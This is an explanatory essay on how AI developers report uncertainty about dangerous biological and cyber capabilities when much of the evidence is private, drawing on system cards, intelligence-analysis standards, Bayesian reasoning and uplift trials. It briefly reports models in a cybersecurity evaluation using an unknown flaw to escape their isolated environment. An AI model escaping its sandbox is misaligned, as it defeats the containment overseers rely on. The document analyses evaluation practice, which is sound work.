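# Reporting uncertainty about dangerous AI capabilities from non-public evidence

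## What non-public evidence about dangerous capabilities is

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. They publish their conclusions in a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards. Much of the material behind those conclusions (test data, methods, results, records) is available only to the company and to the governments and outside testers that work with it. This material is called non-public evidence, and other readers have to judge how far to trust the conclusions without seeing it.

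OpenAI (2026) made a claim of this sort when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It called Astra its "first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability". Critical is the top level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for severe risks. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) has a chapter on the assessment, but few readers could repeat the tests, since OpenAI planned to open the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions only to a group of testers at first. Everyone else can conclude at least that OpenAI judged Astra to have passed the company's own threshold. OpenAI has some reason not to invent this, because the label brings extra safeguards and narrows the market, although a reputation for power also sells models. The claim alone does not show whether another team with the same model would reach the same verdict.

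It is harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one. One success is enough to show that a model can do something, but a failure shows only that the testers, with the tools and time they had, did not get it to. OpenAI, for example, had placed its earlier GPT-5.6 models below Critical because they could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but did not manage autonomous work from end to end in its tests.

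### How an evaluation runs

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) gave an early account of the steps in an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. They wanted developers to state and defend the assumption behind each step. In their account, evaluators work out how the model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for that harm, try to get the model to do them, and act if it can. The last step includes scoring the model's performance, comparing the score with a threshold, and deciding what to do.

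A good worked example is GPT-Rosalind-6, the version of Astra for biology and drug development that OpenAI launched on 30 October 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports the figures.

An evaluation of dangerous capabilities starts from a threat scenario, which specifies an actor, a harm, and what currently prevents the actor from causing it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the actor's existing skills, money and equipment as the lower rungs of a ladder, to which a model may add a few more. A model can explain uranium enrichment but doesn't supply centrifuges, so its explanation is worth little to a novice and possibly a good deal to a state programme. Evaluators have to assume that they have thought of every important route to the harm. Barnett and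 Thiergart consider this assumption defensible, with effort, for human attackers, though difficult to defend when the attacker has a state's resources. They find it much harder to defend when the model acts on its own and may notice a route that no person considered.

Evaluators cannot have the model build a weapon, so they give it a proxy, which is a safer task that should draw on the same ability. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight tests in biology and chemistry, including a set of virology troubleshooting questions. Using a proxy assumes that a model that fails it would also fail the real task. If the model could cause the harm another way, failing the proxy is very weak evidence that it is safe.

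The argument for using a particular proxy can be weak. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of EUREKA-Bench, a test in which the model invents prediction methods for computational biology. OpenAI worries that open-ended scientific creativity could lead towards threats nobody anticipates, and it justifies the test by saying that "we believe" it is a useful proxy for that creativity. Another test in the same system card, from Sequitur Research, had the model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation. However, OpenAI labels EUREKA-Bench exploratory, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists the tests behind its classifications separately from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which tests the classifications depend on.

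Evaluation results also depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, training and time. Evaluators assume they have done enough of it, and they can be wrong by a very large margin. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) cite a public case in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. With better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and a working routine), the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests establish a lower bound on ability but never an upper bound.

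OpenAI wrote in an August update on GPT-5.6 that it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". This is not literally an upper bound, because reasoning effort is one setting among many, and the jump from 5% to 71% came from a different one. For misuse by people, a weaker bound is enough. As Barnett and Thiergart concede, evaluators need only get more out of the model than attackers could, and they have a chance of that if they work with a version attackers cannot obtain. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers such a version, an unreleased variant without biological safeguards that OpenAI gave to outside testers.

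Scoring a test involves choices. On a test of biorisk knowledge that OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% right, where OpenAI took the most frequent answer from 32 attempts. Astra got 63.3%. The two models have the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, and OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who may use it. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%, so most of the 15-point gap presumably reflects a difference in willingness to answer, not in knowledge. To allow for what safety training may hide, OpenAI also computes a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, which is 85.0% for GPT-Rosalind-6. This rise of 6.7 points is smaller than the refusal rate, perhaps because the rate is based on single attempts and the score on the most frequent answer. Question-level results would show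 whether that is the reason. The higher score errs on the side of caution because it assumes the model knew the answer to every question it refused.

The developer then compares the score with a capability threshold, a predefined level of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards. OpenAI's indicative threshold for its High class on this test is 80%. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores below the threshold under one scoring rule and above it under the other. With refusals counted as correct, it passed the threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept it in the High class for biology and chemistry, one level below Critical. This comparison assumes that a test score of 80% marks roughly the point where a model's help becomes dangerous. OpenAI cautioned that the tests measure specific abilities and do not fully assess the capacity to cause biological harm.

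OpenAI decided to release the model only to organisations it approves. Interpreting three passes out of four takes judgment because there is no formula for it. Even a careful reader of similar results can be undecided. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi doubted that those later models deserved the Critical label for biology but was "not so confident that they don't".

Developers sometimes extend a result to models they have not yet trained. To do so, they must also assume that warning signs appear before the dangerous ability does, and early enough for a scheduled test to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart know of no method that could establish either assumption.

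### Why evidence stays back, and which part of it

Governments classify some of the evidence. Information about what a hostile state's hackers can already do is classified, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, and without it an outsider cannot tell whether the testers were any better than the attackers they stood in for. Governments can also keep the evaluation criteria secret. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a government framework for deciding which of the most advanced models companies may release. The group Protect Democracy requested the records, sued for them, and received 132 pages, which in Marcus's view revealed the framework only "very partly".

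Developers also keep evidence private for commercial reasons. The prompts and tools that raise a test score are commercially valuable, and CSIS says the risk of intellectual property theft should limit what developers publish.

Some material is hazardous in itself. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, a network of government AI institutes, cites question-and-answer pairs on how to make weapons as an example. It also warns that a full account of how testers bypassed a model's safeguards would show others how to do the same. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) recommends that companies consider sharing transcripts with outside evaluators, who could then spot incorrect methods, but concedes that detailed transcripts might also reveal hazardous information.

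If evaluators publish a test, even one with harmless questions, its answers can enter the training data of later models, whose scores then partly measure memory. To avoid this contamination, evaluators keep a held-out test set of questions they never publish.

The last group is unpatched vulnerabilities. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had used a previously unknown flaw to leave their isolated environment. Publishing the complete log of such a run before the flaw was fixed would show attackers how to exploit it.

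Details of a software flaw can be made public once it is patched, and an exam once it is retired, but instructions for a pathogen stay dangerous. The reasons for secrecy also differ in who benefits. A developer that cites commercial confidentiality may be protecting a trade secret or hiding a weak test, and outsiders cannot tell which.

How much readers can learn from non-public evidence depends on which part of it is withheld. For Bio-Probe, another exploratory test in the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI collected 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, and asked the model to estimate how likely each experiment was to support a given hypothesis. Only the data are private, so readers still know how many results there are, where they came from and what the model had to do.

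Withholding the method does more damage. Suppose a company announces that outside testers found no uplift above its threshold. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with other resources alone. Companies almost never publish the protocol behind such a summary or the rationale for the threshold, according to *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). Without those, readers can't tell whether the finding came from a demanding trial or a few hours of conversation with the model. If the company also withholds the result, readers have only its conclusion that uplift did not exceed the threshold.

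A public report can also omit the reasoning that leads from a result to a verdict. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists one part of a risk report in its table of contents only as "[Appendix redacted]". The evaluation organisation METR read five passages that are missing from the public version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark each place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions. These marks help because a reader can work around a missing number more easily than a missing step in an argument.

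### What a confidence interval covers

Where the result is public, the developer can attach a confidence interval, a range computed from the data that shows how far a score could move through sampling alone. The AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 questions out of 100 correctly and puts the 95% interval at 74% to 89%. These figures match the Wilson score interval:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

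Here $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers (0.83), $n$ is the number of questions (100), and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The numerator is 0.849 ± 0.076 and the denominator is 1.038, so the interval runs from 0.745 to 0.891. A shorter textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, gives 76% to 90%. The choice of formula matters little here, but it matters a great deal for scores near zero, which claims of safety tend to rely on. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, the shorter formula gives an interval of 0% to 0%, as if the model were certain to fail every time. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%.

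Intervals also help readers avoid reading too much into small differences between scores. A second model with 87 correct answers has an interval of 79% to 92%, which overlaps heavily with the first model's. The same caution applies to scores near a threshold. For example, if the biorisk test for GPT-Rosalind-6 had contained 100 independent questions, the model's score of 78.3% would have an interval of 69% to 85%, which includes the 80% threshold.

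The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and it measures only the uncertainty from that sampling. It does not account for weak elicitation. On a large test, the interval around GPT-4 Turbo's original 5% would have been quite narrow and nowhere near 71%. The formula also leaves out smaller errors in the set-up, such as the one OpenAI fixed on 30 October, when it corrected Astra's score on a SecureBio biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had web search switched on and the models in the comparison did not. Nor does the interval reflect the quality of the proxy. A thousand quiz questions would measure a model's quiz score very precisely without reducing the uncertainty about its usefulness in a laboratory.

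The third omission is how the developer selected which results to publish. Suppose a model's true success rate is 83%, and the developer runs ten separate 100-question tests but publishes only the lowest score. On average, that score will be about 77%. The developer can report it accurately, with a correct uncertainty interval, and still mislead readers about the model.

### The public benchmark as a reference case

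A public benchmark, a test whose questions and scoring rules anyone can download, is a useful standard of comparison for claims that rest on non-public evidence. Such claims may differ from public benchmark results in reliability (whether repeating the evaluation would give the same answer and whether the score tracks the ability in question), verifiability (whether anyone other than the developer can check the claim), and disclosure (how much of the data, method, result and reasoning the public can see).

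Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the most consequential claims are the least reproducible, a pattern they call an evidential inversion. They rate reproducibility as high for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, because the code, model weights and test set are all available. They rate it as moderate for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, "minimal" for summaries of weapons-related testing, and "near zero" for overall conclusions about systemic risk. The ratings are their own judgements, in a position paper where they call for a major machine-learning conference to tighten its rules, but the pattern seems right.

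Their single scale combines disclosure and verifiability, although either can exist without much of the other. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and two British institutes published their own evaluations. Yet Vishwarupe and colleagues judge that third parties still cannot reproduce the safety claims, because key passages remain redacted and the capability tests rely on internal methods. Claims can also be verified with little public disclosure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an audit as rigorous evaluation and verification by a third party with "deep, secure access to non-public information". That access lets the auditor check a claim directly, while everyone else has to trust the auditor's conclusion.

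A public benchmark may be less reliable than a secret one because its questions leak into training data. The AAIMES Network warns that developers can also use released questions to generate similar training material, so only withholding a large share of a test substantially reduces the risk. A secret test can therefore measure a model better than a public one, but the people who rely on the score cannot confirm that it did.

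## How confidence is put into words and numbers

A confidence interval describes the uncertainty in a test score, but readers mostly want to know something broader, such as whether a model could help a novice make a weapon. Any answer to that question also has to include how sure the writer is. Intelligence agencies, whose readers also act on conclusions drawn from evidence they cannot see, have had this problem for much longer than AI companies and have tried several ways of putting uncertainty into words.

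### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets their shared rules for analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015). The directive requires analysts to distinguish two things that people often confuse: likelihood, which is how probable a claim is, and analytic confidence, which is how good the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement are.

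People can assign the same likelihood to two events with different levels of confidence. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and studying the coin further won't change that much. Someone who knows nothing about an election between two candidates might also say 50%, but one decent poll could move them to 80%.

Analysts express likelihood using seven bands, each with a range of percentages. British analysts have a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

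| US terms | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| likely, probable | 55–80% | likely, probable | about 55–75% |
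| very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

The two scales use different terms for some probabilities. An event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst but a "realistic possibility" to a British one, which sounds much more worrying. The American bands touch, so two terms apply to a 20% chance. The British bands have gaps, presumably because analysts can rarely tell 36% from 39%, and no British term covers exactly 50%.

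The UK government prefers words to bare numbers because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. The scale also discourages analysts from writing that something "might happen" without committing to a probability. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts who use a term from outside the scale should explain what it means.

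Analysts rate confidence on a separate, shorter scale of high, moderate or low. ODNI has analysts consider the quantity and quality of their sources and their own understanding of the topic. British analysts rate the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

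ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In "We have moderate confidence that an attack is likely," one reader will take "moderate" as a comment on the evidence, and another as a reason to lower their estimate of the likelihood a little. According to the National Intelligence University, senior officials had complained about sentences like this. Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, told analysts in 2013 to state the two separately, and ODNI wrote the rule into the directive in 2015.

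Separating likelihood from confidence has not worked especially well. The National Intelligence University reviewed the practice in a paper with information up to April 2019, and found that agencies still defined the confidence levels differently and seemed to choose "moderate" for most products. It also objected that the two scales are not independent. In its example, an analyst writes that one country will almost certainly invade another tomorrow, but has low confidence in this judgement. The combination makes no sense, because an analyst with poor evidence has no grounds for giving a probability as high as 95%. The university asked readers whether the agencies should clarify the confidence levels, rebuild them, replace them or leave them alone.

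This is a fair criticism of the levels, but the distinction is still useful. Someone deciding whether to wait for more evidence needs to know how easily the estimate could change, and a probability alone doesn't show that.

### How readers interpret the words

A fixed scale only works if readers know it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested this with 924 members of the public, mostly Australians. Each participant read eight statements from real US intelligence reports, each containing the term "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely". For each one, they gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had in mind.

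The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four formats. One group saw only the words. Another could click on a link to the ICD 203 table, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the term, and a fourth saw the percentages in brackets after the term. The main measure was the overlap between a participant's range and the official one. If someone took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, and ICD 203 defines it as 5–20%, the two ranges share 10 points and together span 19, so the overlap is 53%.

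The average overlap was 32% with words alone, 39% with the link, 40% with the mouse-over and 66% with the percentages in brackets. Fewer than half of the people who had the link clicked on it, and those who did looked up about two of the eight statements. The participants' best estimates fell inside the official band 59% of the time with words alone and 82% with the percentages in brackets. Printing a scale in an appendix therefore does very little for most readers.

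Best estimates of the probability varied more for the negative terms than for the positive ones, with standard deviations of about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" and 13 for "likely" and "very likely". This is unfortunate for reports on dangerous capabilities, since reassuring claims tend to need the negative terms.

The participants were volunteers, not officials who read such reports as part of their job, and people who were better with numbers came closer to the official ranges. Still, the main result has held up elsewhere. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes an experiment with 1,202 online participants and a NATO scale. Their interpretations matched the scale significantly better when they saw numerical ranges, with or without the words, than when they saw words alone, so the improvement seems to come from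 the numbers.

The meaning of a word like "likely" varies more between people than within one person's use, so two colleagues can disagree about it without having any reason to notice. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one person who consistently takes "likely" to mean at least 50% and another who takes it to mean at least 75%.

Analysts often resist numbers because a percentage looks like the output of a calculation. Wintle and colleagues cite a Canadian intelligence unit that printed odds such as "1/10" beside its verbal terms from 2004 to 2011. Its members objected at first but got used to it, and the head of the trial thought the numbers made them pay more attention to their own judgements.

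### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies completed a classified National Intelligence Estimate, their joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes. The CIA released an unclassified white paper on the same subject a week before Congress was to vote on the use of force. The public could not compare the two until the government declassified parts of the estimate after the invasion.

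The Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 report compared the classified version with the public white paper. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document* shows many of the differences side by side. In the classified version, the analysts admitted that they had "little specific information" on Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile, but judged that Saddam Hussein probably had at least 100 metric tons and possibly as much as 500. The white paper said he "probably" had "a few hundred metric tons" but omitted the admission, so the public wasn't told how poor the evidence was.

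The white paper also left out the phrases "we judge" and "we assess", which turned several judgements into statements of fact. Officials told the committee's staff that they had removed the phrases for style, because the paper was supposed to speak for the whole government, not only the intelligence agencies. The paper also omitted the dissent of the head of Air Force intelligence, who disagreed that Iraq's drones were probably meant to deliver biological weapons. Somebody had added the words "potentially against the U.S. homeland" to a sentence on biological attacks, and the officials in charge could not say who. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, pointed out that the changes all went "toward a more dangerous scenario". The Carnegie Endowment (2004), which made its own comparison, described the result as misrepresentation by the intelligence community itself.

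The classified version was also flawed. The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reproduces its list of confidence levels, which assigns "high confidence" to the claim that Iraq possessed banned chemical and biological weapons. After the war, inspectors found no biological stockpiles and no substantial chemical ones. A presidential commission called the main assessments "all wrong" in its *Case Study* of the failure, and found that the analysts had not conveyed how thin their evidence was. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports that the Senate committee also found that they had not adequately explained the uncertainties to policymakers. Within a few pages, a reader with full clearance would have read both that there was "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile and that analysts had "high confidence" in its existence.

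The estimate did not define its confidence levels. Under "moderate confidence", the analysts wrote in a single sentence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. Readers could not tell whether "moderate" applied to both claims. This mattered because the first claim was correct but the second was badly wrong.

Even well-defined confidence levels would not have exposed the worst error. Virtually all the information on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons facilities came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission found that a steady flow of reports on one topic had looked like confirmation even when they all came from the same source. It also found that analysts had reversed the burden of proof, coming to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons, but it found no evidence that political pressure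 had influenced the assessments.

Britain made a similar mistake with a public dossier in September 2002. Its Joint Intelligence Committee had warned ministers that the intelligence was limited, but readers of the dossier got no clear warning. Sir John Chilcot, who led a later inquiry, concluded in a 2016 speech that the judgements "were presented with a certainty that was not justified" (quoted in Business Insider's *CHILCOT*). The UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) lists the reforms that followed an earlier review by Lord Butler. Ministers would publish their own case separately from the intelligence assessment. The committee's assessments gained an "Assessment Base" box describing the extent and depth of the information behind them.

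That box would be a good addition to a system card, which is also the public version of a longer private record. The card's writers can omit a caveat and still be able to defend every sentence that remains.

### What the phrases in AI reports express

AI developers have no shared scale for likelihood or confidence. They do have some favourite phrases, which look similar and do quite different jobs.

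A developer that says it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability is mainly reporting a decision to treat the model as having that capability until it can show otherwise, which is known as precautionary classification. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model had passed a threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. As a statement of likelihood, the phrase means only that the probability is not close to zero, and a developer could honestly use it at 3% or at 90%. Precautionary classification reverses the burden of proof. The Iraq analysts did the same, but they presented the result as a fact about Iraq. The reversal is reasonable in a rule about safeguards, as long as nobody later cites the classification as proof that the model is dangerous.

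"Very low risk" describes how likely a harm is, usually with some allowance for how bad it would be. Anthropic has used "very low" for the risk that its models' own actions, such as sabotage, contribute to a catastrophe. ICD 203 offers little help in interpreting this because its lowest band starts at 1%, and a 1% chance of catastrophe is not low by ordinary standards. Anthropic presumably means far less than that, but readers cannot tell whether it means one in a thousand or one in a million. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for the most extreme ranges, such as 0–1%, especially in fields that deal with rare events. They also note that readers interpret vague terms differently depending on how severe the consequences are, so readers may take "very low" to mean one probability for a data leak and another for a pandemic.

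"No definitive evidence" describes the evidence, so it belongs with statements of confidence. OpenAI used the phrase in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied its safeguards for the High class anyway. The phrase is true whether there is no evidence or strong evidence just short of proof, so readers can't tell from it how likely the model is to provide such help.

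The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mostly expresses uncertainty by describing the state of the evidence. The experts report, for instance, that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological weapons. Readers cannot work out a likelihood from these decisions. On progress up to 2030, the experts treat a slowdown, a continuation of the current pace and a sharp acceleration all as plausible. Only one of these outcomes can happen, so "plausible" cannot mean "likely" for all three, and readers cannot tell whether an acceleration has a 5% or a 40% chance.

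A reasonable defence of this style is that the contributors disagree, and a single number would hide that. But they could publish the spread of their individual estimates, which would show how much they disagree.

A developer that followed the intelligence rules and put the percentages in brackets might write: "This model is unlikely (20–45%) to give a novice substantial help with the hardest steps. We have low confidence in this judgement because we ran one small trial and could not test laboratory work." The developer would then state its decision about safeguards in a separate sentence. This wording is longer than "cannot rule out", and it commits the developer to a claim that could turn out to be wrong.

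### What a reader can infer from a result

Readers who get a result without a probability can estimate one with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of new models have a certain dangerous capability, and that a test catches 80% of the dangerous models and clears 90% of the safe ones. A developer then publishes the result "not found".

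Let $D$ mean that the model is dangerous and $N$ that the test did not find the capability. Then

$$P(D\mid N)=\frac{P(N\mid D)\,P(D)}{P(N\mid D)\,P(D)+P(N\mid \neg D)\,P(\neg D)}=\frac{0.2\times 0.3}{0.2\times 0.3+0.9\times 0.7}=\frac{0.06}{0.69}\approx 0.09$$

Out of 1,000 models, 300 would be dangerous and 700 safe. The test would miss 60 of the dangerous models and clear 630 of the safe ones. Of the 690 models with the result "not found", 60, or about 9%, would be dangerous. That result therefore lowers the reader's estimate of the probability that a model is dangerous from 30% to about 9%, which is reassuring but well short of proof. An unfavourable result would raise the estimate to about 77%, since the test flags 240 dangerous models and 70 safe ones.

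The 9% depends heavily on how good the test is, which outsiders often cannot see. If weak elicitation meant that the test caught only 40% of dangerous models, the probability after a "not found" result would be 22%. A reader who thinks the two versions of the test are equally probable should end up at 16%. Doubt about the method therefore belongs in the estimate, and it moves the estimate back towards the starting point of 30%. This calculation illustrates the National Intelligence University's objection that low confidence in the evidence rules out very extreme likelihoods.

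The calculation also assumes that developers publish their first result. They might instead repeat every unfavourable test once and publish the second result if it is better. If the errors in the two runs are independent, the cleared group would then grow to 108 dangerous models and 693 safe ones, and a "not found" result would mean a 13% chance that the model is dangerous. In practice the same blind spot would probably affect both runs, so the 13% is only a rough guide.

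### What a reader can infer from silence

Often no result is published. Suppose that only 60% of developers take part in testing, that whether they take part is unrelated to how dangerous their models are, and that those who do publish all of their favourable reports but only half of their unfavourable ones.

Out of 1,000 models, 400 never enter the test, and 120 of those are dangerous. Among the 600 that do, the test flags 144 dangerous models and 42 safe ones, and the developers stay silent about half of each, which is 72 and 21. The silent group therefore contains 192 dangerous models and 301 safe ones. In the notation of Bayes' rule, with $S$ for silence,

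$$P(D\mid S)=\frac{0.3\times(0.4+0.6\times0.8\times0.5)}{0.3\times(0.4+0.6\times0.8\times0.5)+0.7\times(0.4+0.6\times0.1\times0.5)}=\frac{0.192}{0.493}\approx 0.39$$

Silence raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 30% to about 39%. This is fairly weak evidence, because most silent developers didn't run the test and have nothing to hide. An American analyst would call danger "unlikely" at either probability. If only 20% of developers took part, silence would raise the probability to just 32%, and readers could almost ignore it.

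In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument that buyers should assume the worst about a seller who stays silent. In a simple example, every developer knows its model's safety score, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Developers can prove their score at no cost, and customers pay according to the score they expect. If everyone stayed silent, customers would assume the average of 50, so every developer above 50 would gain by publishing. The silent developers would then average 25, which gives those between 25 and 50 a reason to publish as well. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible score has no reason to publish, so customers can assume that any silent developer has that score.

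Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that this breaks down when disclosure harms the discloser, for example by helping its competitors. Suppose that publishing does a developer harm equivalent to losing 10 points. A developer with a score of 20 would be left with the equivalent of 10. If it stays silent along with everyone below it, customers assume the average of that group, which is also 10. So it has no reason to publish, and neither does anyone with a lower score. If the loss is 25 points, the bottom half stays silent. At 50 points or more, nobody gains by publishing, and customers learn nothing from silence.

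Publishing a full evaluation can reveal an AI developer's trade secrets or hazardous details. The hazard is probably greatest for the most dangerous models, so a developer with a worrying result also tends to have the best excuse for withholding it. An outsider can ask for something less sensitive, such as the overall result without the questions, and a developer that refuses that too has a weaker excuse.

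Grossman and Milgrom's argument also holds only if customers know that the developer has a result. In the example above they don't, so a developer with an unfavourable report can pass for one of the 40% that never took part. The same problem arises if developers can leave an outside assessment without announcing it. A public list of who had run the test would prevent this, even if it contained no results. If a developer on the list published nothing, the reader could infer that it had withheld an unfavourable report, and the reader's estimate would rise from 30% to 77%, just as if the developer had published it.

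## Trials and expert tests of biological and chemical help

An uplift trial is the closest developers can get to a realistic test of how much a model would help someone develop a biological weapon. It compares how people with and without the model perform on a safer task. Developers also use evidence that is easier to gather, such as question sets and long sessions in which specialists probe the model. They then classify the model by combining a measurement, an expert judgement and a decision about safeguards, which are not always consistent.

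### How an uplift trial works

The organisers recruit people who resemble the attacker in the threat scenario, often novices with some scientific education, and randomly assign them to two groups. The control group can use the internet, and the other group can also use the model, ideally a version without safeguards. Both groups get the same task and the same amount of time. Without random assignment, the more capable participants might end up in one group, and the trial would partly measure that difference in ability.

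Graders then score the work, preferably without knowing which group it came from. The organisers can express uplift as a difference or as a ratio. If 10% of the control group and 20% of the model group succeed, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2. A rise from 1% to 2% has the same ratio, so a ratio means little without the control group's success rate.

Before the trial starts, the organisers should name a primary endpoint, the one result that will answer the trial's main question. A trial with several tasks, each scored for success, partial progress and speed, produces dozens of comparisons, and a few will look impressive by chance. Naming the endpoint in advance stops anyone from presenting one of those as the main result afterwards.

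A trial also needs enough statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a real effect. Increasing power requires more participants, which makes the trial more expensive. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two cheaper approaches. A developer can compare a new model with an older one that it has already judged safe, or test for one specific ability that experts think attackers lack. Trials are therefore rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial only for Anthropic.

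The best-known early study came from RAND, an American research institute, in 2024. Mouton, Lucas and Guest had small teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since the models it tested are several generations old and the teams did no laboratory work.

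Developers usually withhold the exact task and the scoring rubric, and sometimes the thresholds. They have a good reason to withhold the rubric, since a detailed marking scheme for a weapons plan is a guide to writing one. That reason doesn't apply to the number of people in each group, how they were assigned, or whether the graders knew who had used the model. STREAM, a reporting standard for such tests, calls for developers to publish this sort of detail.

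### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that includes filters for dangerous biological content and tighter security for the model's weights. Anthropic's policy requires ASL-3 for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

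In its trial, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, and a group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%. Anthropic had set two thresholds for most of its tests. It could rule the capability out if a result fell below the lower threshold, and it would treat the capability as present or the added risk as significant if a result rose above the upper one.

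| Test | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial (ratio to control group) | 2.8 | 5 | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1 (best of five attempts) | 50% | 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 (success within five attempts) | 50% | 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge (questions answered better than experts) | none | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

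These numbers did not automatically determine Anthropic's verdicts. Opus 4 scored below the lower threshold in the trial, but Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to it to rule the capability out. Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 even though it scored between the thresholds on both virology tasks.

The caution about Opus 4 was statistically right. Anthropic gives both the 25% and the 63% a margin of ±13 points, but its account of the trial does not define the margin. An approximate 95% interval for the logarithm of the ratio $R$ is

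$$\ln R \pm 1.96\sqrt{\left(\frac{s_C}{\bar x_C}\right)^2+\left(\frac{s_M}{\bar x_M}\right)^2}$$

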